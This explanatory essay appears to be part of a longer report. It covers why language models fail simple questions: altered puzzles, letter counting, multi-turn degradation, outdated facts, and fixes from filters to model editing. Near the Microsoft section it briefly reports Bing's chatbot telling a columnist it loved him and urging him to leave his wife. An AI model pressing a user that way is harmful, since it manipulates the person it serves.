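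The format of CORE-100 may have made the prompts less effective. It required the model's choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that had not reasoned beforehand had to choose before following the instructions. Jo blames the same order for InterviewMate's failures. This would help explain why GPT-5.4, which had plenty of room to improve on car wash questions, gained less than half a point in *p*(A) from each prompt. The one clear success came from DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies. But GPT-OSS-120B can also reason first, and breaking down the goal lowered its selectivity by 0.06.

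Wu and colleagues report that short prompts greatly reduced failures on their impossible requests. All 1,145 of those requests contain a trap, so the improvement could come partly from models objecting to every task, whether or not it has one. Retraining a model on car wash questions could cause the same problem, so tests of any fix need to pair each question that contains a trap with a similar one that doesn't.

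### Is the question fair?

The most common complaint is that the question is ambiguous. Kévin never said where his car was, and if it was already at the car wash, he should have walked. Some replies fit that reading, such as one in which Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking over and then driving the car through the wash. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post about the question, argues that listeners assume the ordinary case, in which you have your car with you, unless the speaker mentions something unusual.

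In one condition of Jo's experiment, the prompt removed the ambiguity by stating that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 tries. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the wrong answers, but not most of that model's.

A chatbot could also ask where the car is. Chris Hay, another researcher at IBM, thinks chatbots that constantly asked such questions would quickly become annoying. He is surely right about a question this simple.

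The objection that people fail too is stronger, since 28.5% of Rapidata's 10,000 respondents chose walking. Some probably weren't paying attention, but random answers would explain the whole 28.5% only if 57% of respondents had picked at random and everyone else had chosen driving. It seems more likely that the short distance misled many of them too. A wrong answer to this one question is therefore weak evidence that models fail in a way people don't. But the human score of 71.5% has the same limitation as the models' ordinary scores. Nobody asked these people about the gift card, so we don't know how many chose driving because the car had to be there.

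Finally, people do not normally get advice by making a chatbot choose between two options. A chatbot that can answer freely can mention both possibilities or notice its mistake halfway through. Li and colleagues accept this as a limitation of CORE-100. But the format does not create the failure, because Jo and Horrocks both saw it in free answers, Jo from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Horrocks from the models in his apps. Some models may even do worse when they answer freely. Claude Opus 4.7 chose driving when given two options in one of Opper's sessions. In another, where it could answer freely, it began by recommending a walk to the car wash and a drive home in a clean car.

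## Why do small changes to a familiar question cause errors?

In the car wash question, the short distance pulls models towards the wrong answer. A whole question can do the same if it closely resembles one that appears many times in the training text. A model may give the well-known answer even when a change to the question makes that answer wrong.

A classic puzzle starts with a hundred closed lockers in a row. The first person to walk past opens every locker, and the second closes every second one. The third changes every third locker, closing it if open and opening it if closed. The pattern continues until a hundred people have walked past. How many lockers are open at the end?

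Person *k* changes locker *n* only if *k* divides *n*, so each locker changes once for each of its divisors. Divisors usually come in pairs. For locker 12, the pairs are 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4, so six people change it and it ends up closed. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, because one divisor pairs with itself, as 4 does for locker 16. There are ten squares up to 100, so ten lockers end up open.

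If only the first two people walk past, the first opens all hundred lockers and the second closes fifty, which leaves fifty open. This version requires no thought about divisors, but in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report that a Gemini model answered ten to both versions.

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. All ten models they tested did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 79% to 18%. The first two columns of figures in the table cover all 97 puzzles, and the last two cover a subset of 64.

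| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version (subset) | Easy version, reworded (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 38% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| OpenAI o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
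| OpenAI o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

The last column is a control to check whether the models failed the easy versions because they could not do the reasoning. For this, the researchers put the same logic into a different setting. One original puzzle concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and they can't. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The reworded version replaces the chameleons with fans of three football clubs. Every model did better on the reworded questions than on the easy versions they came from, by 5 to 19 percentage points.

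However, the way the researchers chose the questions makes these gaps look larger. The instructions for writing an easy version required checking that large models still fell for the original answer, and trying again if they didn't, which favours questions that are hard for models. The model that reworded the questions had to answer each new question correctly or start over, which favours questions that are easy for models. The scores therefore show that the failure is easy to provoke, but not how often random changes would cause it.

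The content of the replies is better evidence that the models were recalling the originals. In 22 of its 97 replies, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution very close to the original puzzle's. Some of its right answers also reused the original reasoning. For the easy chameleon question, it adapted the original proof, which uses remainders after division by three, and found that the proof no longer ruled out the chameleons all becoming one colour. It then answered yes without showing how they could.

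Models still missed between 20% and 52% of the reworded questions that were meant to be obvious. One possible reason is that a model can recognise a famous puzzle in disguise. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that stronger models sometimes named the classic problem behind a reworded one. The paper also includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant can switch doors after the host opens one. The contestant should switch in the classic problem but not in the altered one, yet several models still recommended switching.

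### Altered stories and altered sums

Researchers had already tried small changes on stories about false beliefs. Suppose a bag contains popcorn but its label says chocolate. Someone who has read the label but cannot see inside will expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she will see the popcorn. The story is almost the same, but the right answer is different. Song and colleagues cite Ullman (2023), Pi and others (2024), and several more teams who found that minor changes to such stories sharply lowered models' scores. Later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard tests, but simple changes still cause errors.

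These errors could also come from a failed inference rather than from memory. A model might know that people believe what they see but fail to infer that someone can see the popcorn through a transparent bag. It would then give the same answer as if it had recalled the standard story.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested common models on altered school mathematics problems. According to a summary by Malek and colleagues, it changed the numbers in word problems from a popular benchmark and added irrelevant information, and both changes lowered the models' scores. The two changes test different things. If scores drop when only the numbers change, this suggests that a model had partly memorised the problems, because the method stays the same. An irrelevant detail, such as a remark that five of the apples in a sum were small, can mislead even a model that has never seen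 the problem before.

Malek and colleagues tested how irrelevant details affect later models, using newly generated problems that no model could have memorised. In problems with four irrelevant people, adding 60 irrelevant sentences lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 65% to 25%. OpenAI's o1 fell from 40% to 25%, but each condition had only 20 problems, so a drop of that size could be due to chance.

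### Riddles without a trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles. They asked nine models every question ten times without extended reasoning, and gave each of 100 people three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

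| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 81% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating a straightforward question as a trick question. The wording encourages this because people rarely ask how something is possible unless it seems impossible. One altered riddle, for example, includes the question of how a boat filled with people can have more than one person on board. But the human participants read the same wording and mostly gave the straightforward answer.

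The researchers also tested how well the models had memorized the original riddles, by supplying the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is what we would expect if the memorized answer were getting in the way, but it doesn't have to. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini did far better on the altered versions, for reasons the study does not explain.

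In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variations. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking raised the scores without closing the gap.

A chatbot that always answers the familiar version of a question will rarely be wrong, because most people ask that version. If 99 out of 100 people who send the locker puzzle send the original, a model that always answers ten is right 99% of the time. Training on ordinary text and requests therefore does little to teach it to check how many people walked past.

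### How tokens hide spelling

For a long time, models counted two r's in "strawberry". This question was always easy, rather than a hard one that someone had simplified. The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens, not letters.

Most current models use byte-pair encoding to choose their tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this method picks pieces of text by frequency. It starts with very small pieces and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often, until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The method doesn't give the model any record of how those tokens are spelled.

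GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) point out in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that adding a space, a bracket or a capital letter can change the split. They listed 16 ways of writing the word, which together use 22 different tokens, so the model has to learn how each of those 22 tokens is spelled for this one word.

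To test whether hidden spelling causes miscounting, Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on the same text in the same order. In one version, they mixed information about each token's letters into the list of numbers that represents the token. This version counted letters correctly in 27.4% of test questions, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version, so hidden spelling is a cause of miscounting, at least in small models. But the improved model was still wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, so knowing the letters is not enough for a model to count them correctly.

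### After "strawberry"

By August 2025, most leading models answered the strawberry question correctly. Then GPT-5 came out and, in the conversation that Healy posted, counted three b's in "blueberry". Sherwood News reported that GPT-5 also included Indiana and Illinois when asked for the states with an R in their names. A programmer who put both berry questions to a range of models that month found that GPT-5's chat version was right about "strawberry" on all 100 tries but often wrong about "blueberry". Most of the other models got both right, so the fault was in particular models rather than in all language models.

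In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still made mistakes with misspelled and made-up words, such as "strawberry" with an extra r. They picked these examples by hand after a few attempts, so the examples don't show how common the mistakes were. They also suspect that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself.

"Strawberry" has three r's. GPT-5 also answered three for "blueberry", and ChatGPT's voice mode did so for "seventeen", but both were wrong. Perhaps the models had learned that three is the answer to questions of this kind, in which case learning the correct answer for "strawberry" would have caused new errors. With only two cases, though, this could easily be coincidence, since small numbers are natural guesses.

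Tokens do not fully explain the "seventeen" failure. The voice mode had already spelled out the word, so the separate letters were in the text it was continuing when it repeated the wrong count.

### Three ways to get the count right

The simplest fix is for the model to memorise that "strawberry" has three r's. This is like adding a row to LOOK-UP's table of falling times, and it doesn't help the model with "blueberry".

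Another remedy is to write the word out letter by letter and keep count. Each letter then has its own token, so the model doesn't have to know the spelling of a larger token while it counts. *FOR-Prompting* (2025) includes a reply about the made-up word "strarrtrabbbery", in which the model correctly listed r's at positions 3, 5, 6, 8 and 14 and gave the total as five. Probably nobody had put that answer in the training data.

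This procedure works for any word but becomes unreliable for long texts. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake on each letter. It will count a 15-letter word correctly about 98.5% of the time (0.999^15), but a thousand-letter paragraph only about 37% of the time. When Malek and colleagues asked models to count one letter in a paragraph, o3 was right 80% of the time for paragraphs of at least 50 words and 45% for those of at least 150. OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes at either length, while DeepSeek R1 was almost always wrong.

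Finally, the model can write a short program and have a computer run it. Counting the r's in a text takes one line of code, and the length of the text hardly matters. This works even if the model hasn't learned how the word is spelled, because it can copy the tokens into the program, which then counts the letters.

A program helps only if the chatbot has access to one and uses it. ChatGPT's voice mode had a similar option in the "seventeen" conversation. According to the OpenAI employee Landymore quotes, it can pass questions to a more powerful model, but it didn't. When Husk asked why a user's repeated objections wouldn't trigger the handoff, the employee called that a "good point".

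### What the newest models still get wrong

The November 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues allowed no programs or other tools, so the models had to rely on what they had learned and on written reasoning. The questions on mathematics and simple procedures, such as editing and reversing strings of text, are now easy for the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen tries right in 98% of those families of questions, compared with 83% for Claude Fable 5.2 and only 30% for GPT-6 Luna, a small and fast model.

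Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the reply contained the correct result, derived step by step, but then gave a different one. People make such mistakes too, and when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four human testers left one out or added one.

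On this test, models now rarely answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. This error and accepting false premises together account for roughly 440 of the nearly 59,000 replies from all 18 models. That rate depends on how many of the questions resemble famous ones. The riddle study's questions were much better suited to testing for this error, but its models were older and did not reason before answering. Current models with reasoning switched on would probably do better on the altered riddles, though we can't say by how much.

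### Testing with questions nobody has seen

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two ways to edit a question to tell whether a model has memorised the answer or is using a general method. The first edit changes the question's meaning slightly. A model that has memorised the answer will tend to repeat it, while one that works the answer out should change it. The second edit changes only the wording. A model that works the answer out should still be right, while one that memorised it may fail. Both checks are needed because a model that changes its answer after every edit would do well on the first alone.

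The new versions should also be written after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Otherwise the training data may include the answer from the web, as may have happened with some models and the car wash question.

New letter-counting questions are easy to produce, because a program can make up random words and count the letters itself. Suppose a new version of a chatbot is right about "strawberry" 100% of the time, up from 20%. If its accuracy on random words has gone from 20% to 25%, the developers have mostly fixed one word. If it has gone from 20% to 95%, the model has learned a method that works for words in general, and researchers can sometimes confirm this by looking inside it. The test words need to be random, because someone who keeps inventing words until the model fails will always find a failure to report.

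Puzzles take more work because people usually have to write them. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions between May and July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished. They have published only 112 of the 544 questions, so that developers cannot train future models on the rest.

Even new questions test only the kind of task they contain. A model trained on millions of random words until it counts letters almost perfectly may still be unable to do anything else with letters. Rabe and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they gave their model information about spelling. This more than doubled its score on counting letters, but when they asked it to spell 100 words backwards, it got none right and usually wrote the word forwards.

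## Why do long conversations go wrong when short ones go well?

Most of the tests described so far used single questions. In a conversation, the model's input at each turn includes everything that came before, so even a common question can follow a conversation that nobody has tested. If users choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five messages and 10⁴⁵ of fifteen.

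The model's replies are also part of that text. Because of sampling, two people who send the same messages will usually get differently worded replies, so from the second turn on, the model is continuing a different text for each of them. A tester who writes the user's messages in advance has therefore specified only part of the input.

An early mistake also stays in the text, so a language model that has gone wrong once may be more likely to go wrong again. By contrast, the estimates for ten-turn chats with a list-based chatbot treated every turn as an independent risk.

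### Giving an instruction in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 instructions across several messages. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one at a time. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours.

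The instructions covered six tasks: writing programs, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Each of 15 models attempted every instruction ten times with the whole instruction in one message and ten times with it split into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

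Scores were on average 39% lower in relative terms when the instruction came in pieces, though the drop varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 71% on mathematics and from 93% to 46% on database queries.

Models scored 95% as well as on the original when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the new wording was not the cause. The problem also occurs in short conversations. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction in two was enough to cause it, and splitting the instruction further made little difference. The same two models had no trouble translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones. The problem seems to arise when a later message changes what the whole answer should be.

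The simulated users differed from real ones in ways that could raise or lower the score. They always supplied every necessary fact, and the conversation ended in success as soon as the chatbot gave a right answer. Laban and Hayashi therefore expect real conversations to go worse. But real users will often point out a wrong answer when they see one, which might help.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and Hayashi split the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They defined a model's aptitude on each instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

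Aptitude can fall only slightly even when a model fails most of the time. If a task is scored as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets the highest possible aptitude on that instruction, along with the highest possible unreliability. The figures show that models could still complete most of the instructions some of the time. Trying again in a new chat can therefore correct many of these failures. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new conversation.

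Removing randomness does little to make conversations more reliable. When GPT-4o received its instructions all at once, lowering its temperature from one to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversations, its unreliability stayed at about 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. In practice, models are not perfectly repeatable at temperature zero, and one different token in an early reply can change everything that follows.

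### Answering too early

Laban and Hayashi mainly blame early guesses. A model that attempts a full answer before it has all the facts has to make up the missing ones, and later relies on these guesses as if the user had supplied them. On the programming and mathematics tasks, models averaged 31% when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison does not prove that answering early causes failure, because some instructions that invite early answers may also be harder.

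OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 reason in writing before they answer, but their performance fell about as much in long conversations as the other models' did. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

### Do models misread what users want?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a model's early guesses are reasonable, since training rewards helpful answers and users dislike endless questions. But they argue that the model guesses what an average user would want, which may not be what this user wants. And if the user adds a fact without commenting on the last answer, the model may conclude that the answer was acceptable, when the user meant the fact as a correction.

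They separate working out what the user wants from doing it. If *C* is the conversation, *R* a reply and *I* a possible intention, then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

where the sum runs over all possible intentions. GPT-5.2 scored 93% on whole instructions and 49% on instructions in pieces. If misreading explains the entire gap, and a misread instruction never leads to a right answer, GPT-5.2 worked out the intention only about 52% of the time (0.485/0.927).

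Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That may be true when users never say what they want, but it does not fit these experiments. By the last message the user had supplied all the necessary information, and models did well when given the same information in a list.

Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the main model. This raised scores from 49% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 61% to 82% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rose from 54% to 74% with the mediator, but only to 57% with a memory system that looked up facts from earlier turns, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem.

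However, the mediator's success does not support one explanation over the other. The mediator both clarifies what the user wants and removes the model's earlier guesses, because the main model receives only the rewritten request. One of the mediator's rules was to ignore the AI's responses.

### Separating the two explanations

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. If early guesses cause the failures, removing the model's replies should help even when the request is still split into pieces. If the cause is misreading, restating the request should help even when the replies stay. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) includes a condition for each change and one that combines them. The table shows GPT-5-mini's scores.

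| Task and form of the request | Earlier replies kept | Earlier replies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, in pieces | 16% | 74% |
| Programming, restated | 53% | 64% |
| Database queries, in pieces | 4% | 32% |
| Database queries, restated | 32% | 39% |

Each change helped without the other, so both explanations may be partly right. But the experiment used only about 20 programming tasks and 25 database tasks, and the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5-mini had usually failed in an ordinary conversation, which makes the 16% and 4% artificially low. The restated request also included notes on the earlier replies, and these notes covered the replies' errors when the replies were kept in the conversation.

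A fairer test used 107 database conversations that nobody had selected for difficulty. GPT-5.4 mini got 56% right with the conversation unaltered, 69% with its own replies removed, and 76% with the replies removed and the request restated. Removing the replies accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

In Laban and Hayashi's data, GPT-4o scored 91% when it received the pieces of a request as a list in a new chat and 59% when they arrived one by one. When the user ended the piecemeal conversation by sending the whole list, it scored 77%. That final message stated the request as completely as the list in the new chat, so the remaining 14-point gap is hard to attribute to an unclear request. Something earlier in the conversation was still leading the model to wrong answers.

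The earlier replies can even mislead a model that is supposed to check them. In *Agentic Context Management*, GPT-5-mini solved 60% of a small set of hard mathematics problems without help, and 80% when a separate model restated the request from the user's messages alone. When the separate model could also see GPT-5-mini's replies, the figure fell to 40%. Telling the separate model to rely only on the user's requirements did not solve the problem, though these results come from single runs. On balance, the evidence favours Laban and Hayashi's explanation for most of the damage, but Liu and colleagues are right that restating the request helps.

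Newer models still have the problem. On tasks chosen for their difficulty, removing earlier replies raised GPT-5.4's score from 60% to 75%, DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 51% to 70%, and Kimi K2.6's from 60% to 68%. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

In real chats, the damage is often smaller and easier to miss. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then later asked to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Another model judged that about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations contained this kind of error. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the error disappeared in every case they retested. This suggests that length alone did not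 cause the errors, though the replacement also removed the material that the model had been carrying over.

Deleting all of a chatbot's replies would be a poor general remedy, because users refer back to them with requests like "sharpen sentence 2". In simulated support calls for a phone company, the results of each model's technical checks appeared only in its own turns. Three models solved 68% to 79% of the cases with the full conversation. Without their earlier turns, they solved none and repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

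### Facts that the user has replaced

Sometimes the outdated information comes from the user. Someone may ask for gluten-free recipes, then switch to a Mediterranean diet, and still get gluten-free suggestions. Guo, Fang and colleagues call this error stale binding in *When Context Changes* (2026).

Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, texts that changed the value of one item several times, then asked for the item's current value. Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same item. The model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without the changes, so length alone did not cause the errors.

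Guo and colleagues found that the model still held the current value even when it answered with an old one. They trained a probe to read the current value from the model's internal numbers. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 85%, compared with at most about 6% in a control with shuffled labels.

The likely reason involves attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to calculating the next one. A token's share of attention is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Suppose the current value scores two points higher than each old value, so it gets about 7.4 times as much attention as each of them. With one old value, the current value's share is 7.4/8.4, or 88%, but with eight it falls to 7.4/15.4, or 48%. In a simplified model that copies values in proportion to attention, adding old values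 therefore makes the current one less likely to be copied, even though its score has not changed.

A repair can also wear off as the conversation continues. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, Guo and colleagues replaced the update's key, the internal numbers that help determine how much attention the update gets from later tokens, with the key from a run in which the model had answered correctly. This fixed 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation came first. Testing only with an immediate question would therefore have badly overestimated the repair. The intervening turns included another mention of the old value, so the experiment does not show how much harm the extra turns would do by themselves.

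Larger models can handle many more updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer on 32 of 36 tries, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model were right every time. Guo and colleagues then tested models on warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, many of which depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Claude's failures were due to a limit on output length. Both models got all 40 right when they received the final state directly.

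The logs are a harsher test than any normal chat, and they also require a very long calculation. If a single slip makes the answer wrong, an error rate of one in about 1,400 operations would be enough to produce GPT-5.6 Sol's score. These failures may be more like miscounting the letters in a long paragraph than forgetting that somebody changed their diet.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft banned long conversations with its Bing search chatbot, which it had just opened to a limited group of users. Fortune (2023) reported that in a two-hour chat, the bot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

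In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft acknowledged that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the conversation at the end of each session.

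In a later post, Microsoft wrote that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". But according to Fortune, an earlier version called Sydney, which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020, had already rattled some users.

The limit prevented long conversations but did not make the model better at them. Preventing them can raise coverage even if no answer improves. In the example with 1,000 choices per turn, cutting conversations from fifteen messages to five removes nearly all the possible sequences but leaves 10¹⁵, still far too many to test. The limit also doesn't prevent failures that start on the second turn, as many of those Laban and Hayashi found did.

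Microsoft's five-turn limit cut off people who wanted longer chats. Microsoft defended it by saying that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But five turns is ten messages, so the limit must have affected many shorter conversations too.

Users complained, and Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days. Microsoft raised it again to ten on 8 March, when its executive Yusuf Mehdi cited "steady progress" by the engineers, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). By September it was 30. OnMSFT reported that Mikhail Parakhin, also of Microsoft, said almost nobody reached it. He described the limit as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject.

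## What does a fix change, and how far does it spread?

Microsoft's turn limit did not change the model. At the other extreme, a developer can replace the whole model, as OpenAI did three days before Smith made up his campfire questions. The table lists the main kinds of fix, starting with those that change the model least.

| Fix | What the developer changes | Untested inputs it can improve | What it can damage |
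|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or fixed reply | Software around the model | Those that match the filter | Harmless messages that also match |
| System-prompt instruction | Text the model reads before every message | Those the instruction describes | Replies to any other message |
| Tool | Programs the model can call | Tasks of one type, if the model calls the tool | Tasks where the model calls it wrongly |
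| Model editing | Internal numbers linked to one fact | Rewordings of that fact | Other facts, especially after many edits |
| Fine-tuning | Many internal numbers, to imitate examples | Those that resemble the examples, and sometimes others | Skills the examples don't use |
| Reinforcement learning | Many internal numbers, to raise a score | Those where a rewarded approach also works | Behaviour the score ignores |
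| New model | Everything | Any | Anything, including earlier repairs |

### Fixes that leave the model alone

A filter checks text against a list and blocks any match. ChatGPT once told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped expose it. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Edwards, 2024) reports that by late 2024, ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write Hood's name. The filter stops the false claim however the user words the question, which is more than many patches achieve. But it also blocks true answers about Hood and questions about anyone else with the same name, and it doesn't stop false claims about other people.

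An instruction in the system prompt can reach further because it can describe a procedure. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, it told the model to number each letter when asked to count letters, and to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case the user had changed one. Those instructions apply to "blueberry" and to the hundred lockers as much as to any example Anthropic's engineers considered. They help only if the model can carry out the procedure and recognises when to use it. The Claude 4 prompt, published three months later, no longer contained the counting instruction.

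An instruction can also make good replies worse. In *Cancer-Myth*, warnings about false premises did this to replies to medical questions that contained none. The instructions that fixed the car wash question in Jo's short prompt mostly failed in a longer prompt.

Tools do part of the work for the model. A calculator multiplies any two numbers correctly, including pairs nobody has multiplied before, but the model still has to call it and enter the right calculation. If the model calls the calculator for 90% of the calculations it would otherwise get wrong, and enters 98% of those correctly, the calculator fixes about 88% of the errors. It doesn't help the model answer whether someone should walk to a car wash, because the hard part of that question is noticing that the car has to be there.

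### Editing one fact

In model editing, researchers adjust some of a model's internal numbers to change its answer about one fact. This is the clearest test of a narrow fix because researchers know which fact they changed and can work out which other answers should change with it.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain the usual approach with the web browser Chrome. When the model reads "Chrome", one of its layers receives a list of numbers called a key, **k**, and turns it into another list called a value, **v**, which encodes facts such as that Google developed Chrome. The layer does this by multiplying the key by a large table of numbers, **W**, so **Wk** = **v**. To change the developer to Apple, researchers look for a new value, **v\***, that makes "Apple" the likely answer. They then add a correction, **Δ**, to the table so that

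(**W** + **Δ**)**k** = **v\***

The smallest correction that satisfies this equation is

**Δ** = (**v\*** − **v**)**k**ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ**k**)

where **k**ᵀ**k** is the sum of the squares of the numbers in **k**. For a different subject with key **q**, the layer's output changes by

(**v\*** − **v**) × (**k**ᵀ**q**) / (**k**ᵀ**k**)

The last fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is zero, the other subject keeps its old value. If it is 0.3, the other subject gets 30% of a change meant only for Chrome. Practical methods add terms that protect other facts, but they face the same difficulty. A reworded question about Chrome produces almost the same key, so the edit carries over to it. A question about something that follows from the new fact may produce a very different key, and then the edit has little effect.

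Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test those consequences. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what should be true after that edit. It also shows Park and colleagues' results for each type of question, from a test of 100 edits about other well-known subjects. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are established editing methods, and SUIT is Park and colleagues' own.

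| What the model should answer after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carminowe's sibling is Prince (logical consequence) | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's profession (two steps) | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is Carminowe (two steps) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prince Roger Nelson's sibling is Carminowe (another name) | 13% | 100% | 100% |
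| Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Prince's mother is the same as before | 22% | 60% | 50% |

With the two better methods, the model still gives the new fact when a question uses another name for the subject, but usually not when the question is reversed. It can name Carminowe as Prince's sibling and then fail to name Prince as Carminowe's. The question about Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so the model has to work out who the founder is before it can use the edited fact. The editing methods change early layers, and the computation may already have passed those layers by the time the model identifies Prince.

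The zeros are probably too low. On the same type of question, Cohen and colleagues measured averages of 14% to 39% for three editing methods on the much older GPT-2. MEMIT's 13% for alternative names also looks odd, since every method they tested scored at least 87% on those.

When an edited model gets a consequence of the new fact wrong, the edit has usually disrupted the model's knowledge of related facts rather than left its old belief in place. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures in a Llama model edited with a method called ROME. The model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the others it declined to answer, named something else or wrote unrelated text.

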